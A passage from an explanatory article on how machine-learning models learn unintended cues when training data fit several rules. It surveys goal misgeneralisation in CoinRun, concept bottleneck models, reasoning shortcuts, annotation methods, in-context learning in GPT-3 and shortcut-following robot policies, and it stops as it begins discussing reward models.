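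Counting cues is partly a matter of judgement. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of pictures that each show two digits, one above the other. Pictures of two zeros are labelled "zero", and pictures of two ones are labelled "one". People see two cues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of either zero would also predict the label, as would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong says the unlabelled data show which cues matter. If they include a zero above a one, it becomes useful to distinguish top from bottom, whereas digits whose left and right halves don't match would make other distinctions useful.

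### The agent that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity arises in *reinforcement learning*, where a program called an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

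When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Another of their experiments is closer to the cats and dogs. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

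*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a formal result. If a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments, though the result does not establish that it will.

One remedy is to change the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods and mixes of levels by testing agents on levels where the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour, such as mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Agents that did badly there still tended to reach the corner, so they could still navigate. For this approach to work, someone must recognise the two possible goals and build levels that distinguish them.

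The other remedy is to let the agent ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun with several rules for deciding when to ask. Help always improved performance, but under the rules that used the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The researchers found that the internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. A misplaced coin therefore could not make the agent uncertain.

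In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying an unfamiliar picture. The problem would then be motivation, meaning whether the system acts on our preferences about when to ask, rather than inference. That may be true of systems with broad knowledge of what people want. The CoinRun agent did not have that knowledge, and its first problem was that it lacked the information to form a question.

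### Aligned AI's demonstrations

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has applied similar ideas to classifiers and agents. Armstrong calls the general task *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story for the company. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, then adapted a pretrained image model to tell them apart. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness. The company's algorithm used the unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier that also fitted the labels. The researchers then displayed the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. From these two pictures alone, a person could tell that the second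 classifier detected tanks.

The demonstration makes the idea easy to understand but is weak evidence for the method. The post illustrates the result with small samples of pictures and gives no accuracy figures. A reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that a forthcoming paper would give the details.

Aligned AI also published a benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written on them and the other faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The task is to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without labels for the mismatched pictures. On a balanced test set, two classifiers that both read the word would average 75%, because one would score 100% and the other 50%. Average accuracy therefore has to be well above 75% to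 be good evidence that the classifiers learned both features.

The company reported 92.5% accuracy when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. DivDis tends to work best when about 50% are mismatched, so this would be a useful improvement when mismatched pictures are rare. But the company had not published its method when it released the benchmark.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an algorithm called ACE to the coin problem. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any rewards. From this, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. For each function, the researchers could show a person a picture that scored highly on it, and ask which was correct. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps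 on the new levels using the chosen function.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing it, so the standard agent's 59.13% doesn't show that it was looking for the coin. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence that its goal had changed. It also had extra practice on the new levels, and the researchers don't report how a standard agent would have done with the same practice. That practice took few steps compared with the 200 million in the original training, so it probably doesn't explain the gain by itself.

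Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary, so their results show that a program can find both goals in this game but not how ACE finds them. Researchers can test or improve such methods by working with DivDis and D-BAT.

### What the person has to understand

DivDis has the user label a particular picture, so they only have to recognise that a white cat is a cat. Aligned AI's method shows the user an example of each of two rules and has them choose between the rules. One answer can then identify the intended rule, but the user has to see what distinguishes the examples. This is easy with tanks and sunshine, and would be much harder with two X-rays that differ in a small hospital token and dozens of medical details.

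In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this by having a robot explain what it is uncertain about. In one of their examples, a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot starts with a list of features, such as distance from a laptop and from people. An earlier method by some of the same researchers sorts these features into those the person demonstrated well, those demonstrated poorly and those that don't matter.

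The robot then keeps what it learned about the first group, treats the second as unknown and assumes that the third has almost no effect. It picks the pairs of movements that should reduce its uncertainty the most when compared, and asks the person which movement in each pair they prefer. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs in this way improved the reward after five questions by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning. The largest improvement was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

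However, participants did not clearly prefer having explanations, and one was unsure how much weight to give the highlighted feature compared with the others. Explanations also sometimes reduced performance in the simulations after many questions, because answers about one feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the rest.

The study gave the robot the correct division of features, so it tested the questions, not whether the robot could discover what it had misunderstood. The earlier method for finding poorly taught features measures how much they vary across the demonstrations. It would probably not help with the black cats and white dogs, because colour is as consistent within each class as species is.

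## What kinds of annotation carry the missing information?

A user can label a white cat only if somebody has a picture of one. An engineer who has nothing but black cats and white dogs might instead ask annotators to record more about the pictures already in the collection. To see whether this would help, take two rules that fit the class labels equally well, such as the colour rule and the shape rule. Would an annotator who meant shape write anything different from an annotator who meant colour? By Bayes' theorem, an annotation *a* on a picture *x* multiplies the odds of shape over colour by

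P(*a* | *x*, shape) / P(*a* | *x*, colour)

If both annotators would write the same thing, this ratio is 1 and the annotation leaves the odds unchanged.

Tagging each picture "black" or "white" does not supply the missing information, because both annotators would tag a black cat "black". The tags also divide the pictures exactly as the class labels do, so a network with one output for "cat" and another for "black" would have identical targets for both. It could reduce both losses to zero by computing fur colour once and using it for both outputs.

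The tags could help a learner that already knows what the words mean. If it can recognise black things in general, and assumes that engineers wouldn't record the same property twice, it can conclude that "cat" means something other than black. A newly initialised network has no such knowledge. More detailed tags, such as "brown" and "dark grey", would vary among the cats and so could teach a network about colour, but somebody would still have to specify whether the network should use colour or ignore it.

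### Predicting named attributes first

A *concept bottleneck model* learns from such tags to predict a set of named attributes, called concepts, and then predicts the class from those alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes this as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps an image to concepts and *f* maps the concepts to an answer. For a knee X-ray, *g* might predict whether there are bone spurs and *f* the severity of arthritis. Engineers can train the two parts separately or together, and the resulting models are about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor can inspect the predicted concepts and correct a wrong one.

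With black cats and white dogs, the concepts might be "cat-shaped" and "black". Their tags are identical in every training picture, so *g* could predict both from fur colour. It would then label a black dog "cat-shaped", and the concept's name might lead an engineer to think that the model had got the dog's shape wrong, when it had not used shape at all.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found similar problems in practice. It used tools that trace a prediction back to parts of the input, and the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), by contrast, found that models could connect concepts to the right parts of a picture when, among other things, the concepts in the data did not always occur together, a condition that the black cats and white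 dogs violate.

A model's output for a concept can also carry more information than the concept's name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an artificial task in which the true values of three concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A model that had to predict the answer from only its outputs for those concepts reached 95.9%, so the outputs must have contained other information about the input. Small differences in a "cat-shaped" score could similarly encode the shade of the fur.

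More recent work has measured how much correlation such methods can tolerate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested probes, which are simple classifiers like the decoders described earlier. Their scores held steady until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, then fell. Scores for another method, SSAE, held steady up to a correlation of 1.0. At 1.0, each concept's value determines the other's, so SSAE can't have separated them using concept tags alone. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

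### Counting the wrong concepts that give the right labels

The theory of this problem is clearest for *neuro-symbolic* models, in which a neural network extracts concepts and a fixed logical rule derives the label from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies *reasoning shortcuts*, which are wrong concepts that fit the training labels as well as possible. In its main example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

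Their theorem counts the assignments of concepts that fit the labels:

Σ_*α* 1[ *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data ]

Here *g* is the true combination of concepts in a picture, *α*(*g*) is the combination the network predicts, and *β* is the rule that gives the label. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of the assignments counted is correct, and the rest are shortcuts.

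The formula shows what tags contribute in the cat and dog example. Suppose the fixed rule is to answer "cat" whenever the network reports "cat-shaped". The network can give any of four reports for each of the four kinds of animal, so there are 256 possible assignments. The labels allow two reports for black cats and two for white dogs but don't restrict the reports for white cats or black dogs, so 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 assignments fit. If annotators also tag the shape and colour of every training picture, only 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 fit.

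The tags fix the network's output only for black cats and white dogs. Each of the four rules from the earlier table (shape, colour, both required, either suffices) accounts for 16 of the 64 assignments before tagging and four of the 16 afterwards, so each rule's share is still a quarter. Tagging white cats as well would leave four assignments, and adding black dogs would leave one.

The count also falls to one if the training pictures have tags and the network's shape output can depend only on the animal's shape and its colour output only on the animal's colour. Marconato and colleagues tested this kind of restriction, which they call disentanglement, on two tasks. In one, which was to add two handwritten digits, the restricted networks processed each digit separately. Among networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 82.9% and 100% of the unrestricted ones had learned a shortcut,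 compared with none of the restricted ones. An engineer can separate two digits by cutting the picture in half, but can't separate a cat's shape from its colour this way.

Both of those training sets contained every combination of concepts, so full coverage does not always prevent reasoning shortcuts. The label can still be too coarse. If the task is to say whether three bits contain an odd or even number of ones, four combinations of bits fit each answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) counts 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of assigning concepts to inputs that always give the right answer. If the network must also be able to reconstruct the bits from its concepts, 4! × 4! = 576 remain. The cat and dog example avoids this problem because only the shape rule fits a full grid of labels.

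Marconato and colleagues also tested models on addition, with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in the training set. They scored predictions of both the sums and the digits with F1, which accounts for false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. Three kinds of model scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums but no more than 0.3 on the digits, even though they processed the digits separately. Adding concept labels, which identify the digits, raised the digit score appreciably for only one model, to 21.5. Combining those labels with two other penalties raised the three models' digit scores to 96.2, 47.2 and 98.5.

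A second task sometimes works better. In another experiment, models trained to predict both the sum and the product of two digits scored between 98.3 and 99.8 on the digits themselves. The sum and product together rule out assignments that would fit either one alone. A second label for the cats and dogs would have to vary within each species to have a similar effect. "Barks" would only repeat the existing division, whereas breed would push the network to learn differences in shape among black cats.

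The gains are smaller on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Adding concept labels raised one model's score on the concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score on the correct driving actions from 71.4 to 68.2. The researchers found that some of the concept labels were poor, particularly those needed for turning left.

Concept bottleneck models are harder to correct than these systems because they usually learn the final rule as well as the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can greatly increase the number of shortcuts. Even if the model correctly reported "cat-shaped" and "black", its last layer could still use either to predict the training labels, so accurate concepts don't guarantee the intended final rule.

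### Marking where the answer is

Another option is to have annotators mark the parts of a picture that should not affect the answer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to minimise

classification loss + λ Σ_*d* (*A_d* · ∂/∂*x_d* Σ_*k* ln *p_k*)²

plus a small penalty on the weights. *A_d* is 1 if the annotator marked input *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and *p_k* is the predicted probability of class *k*. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input would change the logarithms of the probabilities. The penalty therefore discourages the network from responding to the marked areas, and λ sets its strength.

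They tested this on five-by-five-pixel pictures in which two rules were completely confounded. In one class, the four corners were all the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. Pictures in the other class had neither property. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, the network learned the top-row rule instead. Fifty marked pictures were enough if every training step included some of them.

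These marks pass the test because an annotator who meant the corner rule would not have marked the corners as irrelevant. They also worked without a conflicting picture. In a larger experiment, each handwritten digit had a grey corner patch, and the patch's shade depended on the digit. Without marks, test accuracy was only 55% when the shades became random. With the patches marked, accuracy was 96%, the same as that kind of network achieved on ordinary digits.

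Ross and colleagues also found, without using any marks, the second rule in the small pictures. They trained one network, identified the pixels it was most sensitive to, and penalised a second network for using them. The second network learned the top-row rule. A third network, which could use neither set of pixels, did no better than guessing. This procedure needs only the training set, unlike the methods that make classifiers disagree on unlabelled pictures, but a person still has to choose between the resulting networks.

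Marking a region works here because the two cues occupy different pixels, whereas a cat's colour and shape occupy the same ones. The two-weight model avoids this problem because colour is a separate input. If an annotator marks that input as irrelevant, the weights (1, 0) fit every picture with no penalty, so the model uses only shape. With photographs, the annotator needs a way to mark a property rather than a place.

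### Changing one property and keeping the label

One way to supply the missing information is to recolour a black cat white, leave everything else unchanged, and keep the label "cat". An engineer who wanted a detector of black fur would give the white copy the other label, so the pair distinguishes detecting cats from detecting black fur. The pair can do this even if the copy has no class name. If the two-weight model must give both versions the same output, then *s* + 2*c* = *s* − 2*c*, where *s* is the shape weight and *c* the colour weight, so *c* must be zero. A large network could memorise one pair, so it would need many.

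The edit must change only one of the cues and look realistic enough that the network doesn't treat edited pictures as a separate case, as some networks may have done with the photographic negatives described earlier.

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg tested edits to objects and backgrounds, which are easier to separate than fur and shape. They used photographs from nine broad classes, with boxes or outlines marking each object. One kind of edit kept the object and the label but scrambled the background. The other removed the object and filled the gap, and they trained the network not to predict the original class for these images. They removed a whole rectangle because a hole with the object's outline would still have revealed what had been there.

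They then placed each test object on a background from a different class:

| Training method | Accuracy with a conflicting background |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.5% |
| Penalty for responding to the background | 48.5% |
| Object removed and the gap filled by a generative model | 50.0% |
| Background scrambled | 53.3% |
| All three combined | 55.5% |

The combined method scored 81.9% on ordinary pictures, almost the same as ordinary training. But the quality of the edit mattered, as filling the gap with copies of the background lowered accuracy on conflicting backgrounds to 45.9%.

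The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about region marks, because a network can respond to the right region and still extract the wrong information from it. A much stronger penalty concentrated the network's sensitivity on the object about as much as training with scrambled backgrounds did, but its accuracy on conflicting backgrounds was 45.9%, compared with 53.3% for the network trained with scrambled backgrounds.

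### Explaining the answer in words

A person could also write "this is a cat because of its shape". Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested such explanations on a completely confounded task in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. An agent in a simulated room earned a reward for choosing the odd one out of four objects. In training, the correct object differed in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which property it relied on.

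Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the three properties, such as "Correct because it is uniquely red". The researchers generated these explanations automatically and did not tell the agent how to use them.

| Explanations in training | Test choices |
|---|---|
| None | Colour 55.4%, shape 24.2%, texture 15.4% |
| Colour only | Colour 95.5% |
| Shape only | Shape 87.5% |
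| Texture only | Texture 86.2% |

The rewards were the same in every condition, so the explanations determined which property the agents learned to use. Each result is an average over three training runs, but the differences are large. On related tasks, explanations drawn at random from other situations didn't help, so the gain didn't come merely from having something extra to predict. Supplying explanations as an input didn't help on those tasks either, and the agent had to learn to produce them to benefit.

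The correct object in this task was always unique in all three properties, but it might be a red triangle in one episode and a red square in another, so the agent could learn what "red" meant separately from "triangle". The cats and dogs example lacks this variation. If "because it is cat-shaped" accompanied only pictures of black cats, a network could learn to produce the phrase whenever it detected black fur. For a network without any prior knowledge of language, the explanation would add no information to the label.

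Explanations of the black cats could work if the network learned the words for colour and shape from other pictures, such as black shoes and white cups. Those pictures don't need cat or dog labels, but colour and shape have to vary separately across them.

### Grades, votes and comparisons

Annotators can also give more precise answers to the original question. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, compare ordinary *hard labels*, which name one class, with *soft labels*, which give a degree of fit or a probability for every class. They measure each by the number of comparisons it supports of the form "*x* is closer to *y* than to *z*". With *n* pictures and *k* equally common classes, the numbers are

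hard labels: *n*(*k* − 1) + *n*²(1 − 1/*k*)

soft labels: *kn*(*k* + *n* − 2)/2

For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, hard labels support 5,100 comparisons and soft labels support 10,000. With ten classes, hard labels support 9,900 and soft labels 54,000. The researchers assume that a soft label costs about *k* times as much as a hard one, where *k* is the number of classes, because the annotator has to consider every class.

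These formulas count comparisons without considering whether any of them distinguish shape from colour. The two-weight model shows when a grade does. A typical black cat has a shape input of 1, a colour input of 2 and a target of 1. Now add another cat with a target of 0.5:

| Why the second cat gets a lower grade | Its inputs (shape, colour) | Weights that fit both cats |
|---|---|---|
| It is equally black but looks somewhat like a dog | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0), so only shape |
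| It is equally cat-shaped but dark grey | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5), so only colour |
| The picture is faint, which weakens both cues | (0.5, 1) | Any weights that fitted the first cat |

Grades can separate the cues even if the dataset has no white cats, as long as the intended cue varies within a class and the annotators respond to that variation. Grades that reflect only the clarity of the picture are more precise than single labels but just as ambiguous. Votes from several annotators have the same limitation, although fifty votes on an unusual-looking black cat might produce a useful grade.

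Sucholutsky and colleagues compared these kinds of label on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures described earlier. With 80 training pictures per class, hard labels gave an average cross-entropy of 1.80, and labels averaged from about 50 votes gave 1.67, where lower is better. Softening the hard labels by the same amount for every picture gave 1.71, so about two-thirds of the improvement required no information about individual pictures. With eight pictures per class, the best human labels gave 2.12 and the uniformly softened ones 2.13.

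Human labels had a clearer advantage on test pictures that differed more from the training set, as in Peterson and colleagues' study of the same pictures. But more judgments did not always help. The researchers collected over 350,000 ratings of how typical each picture was of its class, and when there was little training data, networks trained on labels made from these ratings did worse than networks trained on hard labels.

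For similarity judgments, people compare images directly. If the images show two black cats and a white dog, people will say that the cats are more alike whether they are thinking of species or colour. Comparing three black cats could reveal differences in shape, but the answers might also reflect pose or background. Asking whether a white cat is more like a black cat or a white dog separates species from colour, provided that people are told which of the two to compare. But this requires an image of a white cat, and simply labelling that image would also separate the cues.

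Similarity judgments also take a lot of work to collect. Sucholutsky and colleagues gathered 49,500 for two sets of 100 pictures, about five for each possible pair within a set.

### What the annotator has to know

The cheapest annotation per picture is not always the cheapest way to settle the rule:

| Annotation | Can it separate shape from fur colour here? | Cost | What the annotator must know |
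|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" or "white" tags | No | One tag per picture | What the words mean |
| Region marks | Poorly, because the cues share pixels | 50 to 1,000 marked pictures in Ross and colleagues' small example | Where the unintended cue is |
| Recoloured copies | Yes | One realistic edit per copy | Which property should not matter |
| Verbal explanations | Only if the network can learn the words elsewhere | One explanation per example | Which property should matter |
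| Soft labels | Only if the grades follow shape within a species | About *k* times a hard label | How well the picture fits each class |
| Similarity judgments | Rarely, without conflicting pictures | Up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs | In what respect to compare |
| Labels on new conflicting pictures | Yes | Finding the pictures, then one label each | Only the class |

The last option, adding conflicting pictures, requires the least of the annotator, who can label a white cat "cat" without thinking about colour. In the earlier cat and dog experiment, replacing 10% of the training set with such pictures raised accuracy by 17 points. Recolouring is the best substitute when such pictures don't exist, but somebody must already suspect that colour is the problem. Region marks and explanations also depend on the annotator identifying the right cue.

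Some recent methods need fewer annotations. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) considers a model that learns digits from their sums. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. One labelled picture of each digit can resolve the ambiguity, because the model can compare new digits with these examples. For cats and dogs, the example pictures would have to differ from the training set. A white cat as the example of "cat-shaped" would help to resolve the ambiguity, but a black one would not.

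The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues found no method that works everywhere. Neither full concept labels nor a few examples per concept eliminated the shortcuts in the driving task. In the worst case, annotators must label every combination of concepts, which is more than two million for 21 binary concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that checking in advance whether a task allows shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large case.

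Other methods are designed to find the unintended cue automatically. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts influence one another inside a vision model. Without human annotation, it found that one model associated freight cars with graffiti and hummingbirds with bird feeders, which agreed with earlier findings. The paper defines a spurious cue as one that the model relies on but that rarely accompanies the class in an unbiased environment. Somebody would still have to supply information about such an environment for the black cats, because every cat in the training set has black fur.

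Engineers can also get the concept labels from a large pretrained model. This is much cheaper than employing people, but Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

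## Do large pretrained models escape the ambiguity?

Some of the annotations that fail with a newly initialised network would work with a learner that already had the concepts "cat", "black" and "shape". Large language models and image-text models come close to this. Engineers first train them on enormous collections of text, or of pictures with captions, and then give them a particular task. This *pretraining* probably includes many white cats and black dogs, even if the engineer's pictures for the task include none.

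Results from Kim's network, which was pretrained on ImageNet, suggested that earlier training can favour shape. A language model has a further advantage because it can use the class name. Suppose an engineer who wanted to detect black fur would call the class "cat" only once in 1,000 cases, while one who wanted to detect cats would almost always call it that. Seeing that name then multiplies the odds for shape by about 1,000. A learner that started at 3:1 for colour would move to about 333:1 for shape before seeing any pictures.

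### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule OpenAI's GPT-3 follows when two rules fit its examples. They put 16 labelled examples in its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers, without retraining the model. In one task, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so sentiment and subject both fitted the labels. They then asked GPT-3 to label texts where the two cues disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

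They compared a basic version of GPT-3 with one that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Both versions relied much more on sentiment than on cues such as length or punctuation. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the basic version tended to use surface cues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. When detecting toxic comments, neither version clearly relied on one feature more than another.

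These preferences help an engineer who wants the usual task but get in the way when the engineer wants a different one, so Si and colleagues added hints to the prompt. The table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed the intended cue, averaged over tasks. The middle column leaves out the sentiment tasks, where the model already preferred the usual cue.

| Hint | Intended cue is the usual one | Intended cue is the other one |
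|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Class names that describe the cue | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| An instruction that names the cue | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| Some examples where the cues disagree | 68.5% | 51.6% |

Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words such as "short" and "long" worked about as well as adding conflicting examples, so a name can supply the missing information. But when the model preferred the usual cue, even an explicit instruction to use the other one raised its score to only 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

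Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on people as well as models in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and the task was to work out which determined the label, X or Y. After one example of each class, people and many of the models scored about 50% when the instruction did not name the relevant category. In one task, however, people scored 100% because they had a strong preference for assuming that the word "not" mattered. When the instruction named the category, people were almost perfect and the largest models trained on human feedback came close, but neither size nor human feedback was enough alone.

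Tamkin and colleagues also ran tests with up to 20 examples in which the features varied. The best model identified the intended task more reliably than the people, but every model fell well short of an ideal learner. If the two features vary independently, only one in 16 sets of five examples leaves the task ambiguous, so a learner that is still unsure after ten examples is usually failing to use evidence it already has. Training the weaker models on a few ambiguous tasks greatly improved their performance on new ones.

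Both experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The pattern is more likely to last, because any strong prior helps when it matches the engineer's intention and otherwise has to be overcome.

Pretraining also affects what happens when engineers *fine-tune* a model, or continue its training on examples of a particular task. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studies relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. All 11 models tested generalised better on new relations derived from familiar ones whose answers a linear decoder could already read before fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model was wrong, its answer was among the decoder's top three 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The training data were not confounded, but the result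 fits the two-weight model, where a head start for shape changed the rule that training produced.

### Text classifiers and their shortcuts

Fine-tuning a pretrained model as a classifier loses part of the benefit of pretraining. Engineers usually attach a new output layer with numbered classes, so the model keeps its knowledge of language but never receives the class names.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in fine-tuned versions of BERT and its more heavily pretrained successor RoBERTa. One task was MultiNLI, where the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used a large language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that correlated with a class in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language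 model edit the texts to remove each pattern without changing the right answer, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

The last step distinguishes correlations in the data from cues the classifier uses. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its class by ten, yet neither classifier relied on it. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. They included words shared between the sentences, which suggest the second follows from the first, and negation, which suggests a contradiction.

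On HANS, a test set where shared words don't reveal the answer, BERT scored 52.4%, about the same as guessing, and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. Stronger pretraining had therefore considerably reduced reliance on this shortcut. The best remedy, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that receives only the surface patterns, raised the scores to 65.0% and 78.6%. The simple model accounts for what the patterns can predict, so training does less to make the classifier learn them.

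On toxic comments, by contrast, RoBERTa's accuracy in the worst group was 55.7%, three points lower than BERT's. Both models did poorly because they associated mentions of certain groups of people with toxicity. Pretraining may not help with this cue because the same association is common in the text the models learned from. Ravuru and Srivastava's program found patterns that defined groups of comments automatically, and retraining the last layer with those groups raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1% for RoBERTa and 71.8% for BERT. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with groups that people had labelled by hand.

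The program saves the work of labelling groups, but it still needs comments from every group, including non-toxic comments that mention the groups concerned. It also misses any cue that a short piece of code can't detect, such as a writer's style. The same remedy doesn't suit every task, since retraining the last layer did not help with the sentence pairs.

### Robots that ignore instructions

A robot can be told which task to do and still follow a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies build on pretrained image-text models. In training, each of two tasks always came with its own camera viewpoint, so either the instruction or the viewpoint was enough to identify the task. In the tests, the researchers swapped the viewpoints.

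The table shows how often each policy completed the instructed task and how often it attempted the task that usually went with the viewpoint. "Scrubbing" is the researchers' remedy.

| Policy | Completed the instructed task | Followed the viewpoint | Completed it after scrubbing | Followed the viewpoint after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
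| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |

Three of the five policies followed the viewpoint almost every time, although every test included the instruction. SmolVLA never took this shortcut but still completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. The choice of pretrained model mattered. When the researchers rebuilt SmolVLA on Qwen2.5-VL, the policy often followed the viewpoint and rarely succeeded, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the image-text models they tried.

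Scrubbing, like Kim and colleagues' method, is a form of adversarial debiasing. It penalises visual features that reveal the task. Such a penalty couldn't favour shape over colour in the cats and dogs example, but here the model receives the instruction through a separate input, so the penalty affects only the viewpoint.

A new decoder could still identify the task from the visual features after training meant to remove that information. Gerigk and colleagues think the penalty worked by constantly changing how the network represented the viewpoint, which made the instruction a more stable cue. Penalising attention to the picture was less effective. π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of the swapped tests, even though the researchers' measure attributed over 90% of the influence to language.

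In another test, a physical robot had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup and a blue towel always accompanied the instruction "left", and a green cup without the towel always accompanied "right". In all 40 trials with these cues swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cues instead of the instruction. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40.

These results come from one training run per version of the physical robot, and from only two tasks at a time. In the simulation, one of the three scrubbed π0.5 policies still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, and the three policies' average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength partly by its results on swapped tests, which is the same kind of leak as in the cat and dog experiments.

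### What does a preference refer to?

Companies that build chatbots often ask people which of two answers is better. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual loss for one comparison is

−ln *σ*(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where *r* is the score and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The loss falls as the gap between the scores grows. Each comparison is a single label, even if the preferred answer is more accurate, longer and more polite all at once.

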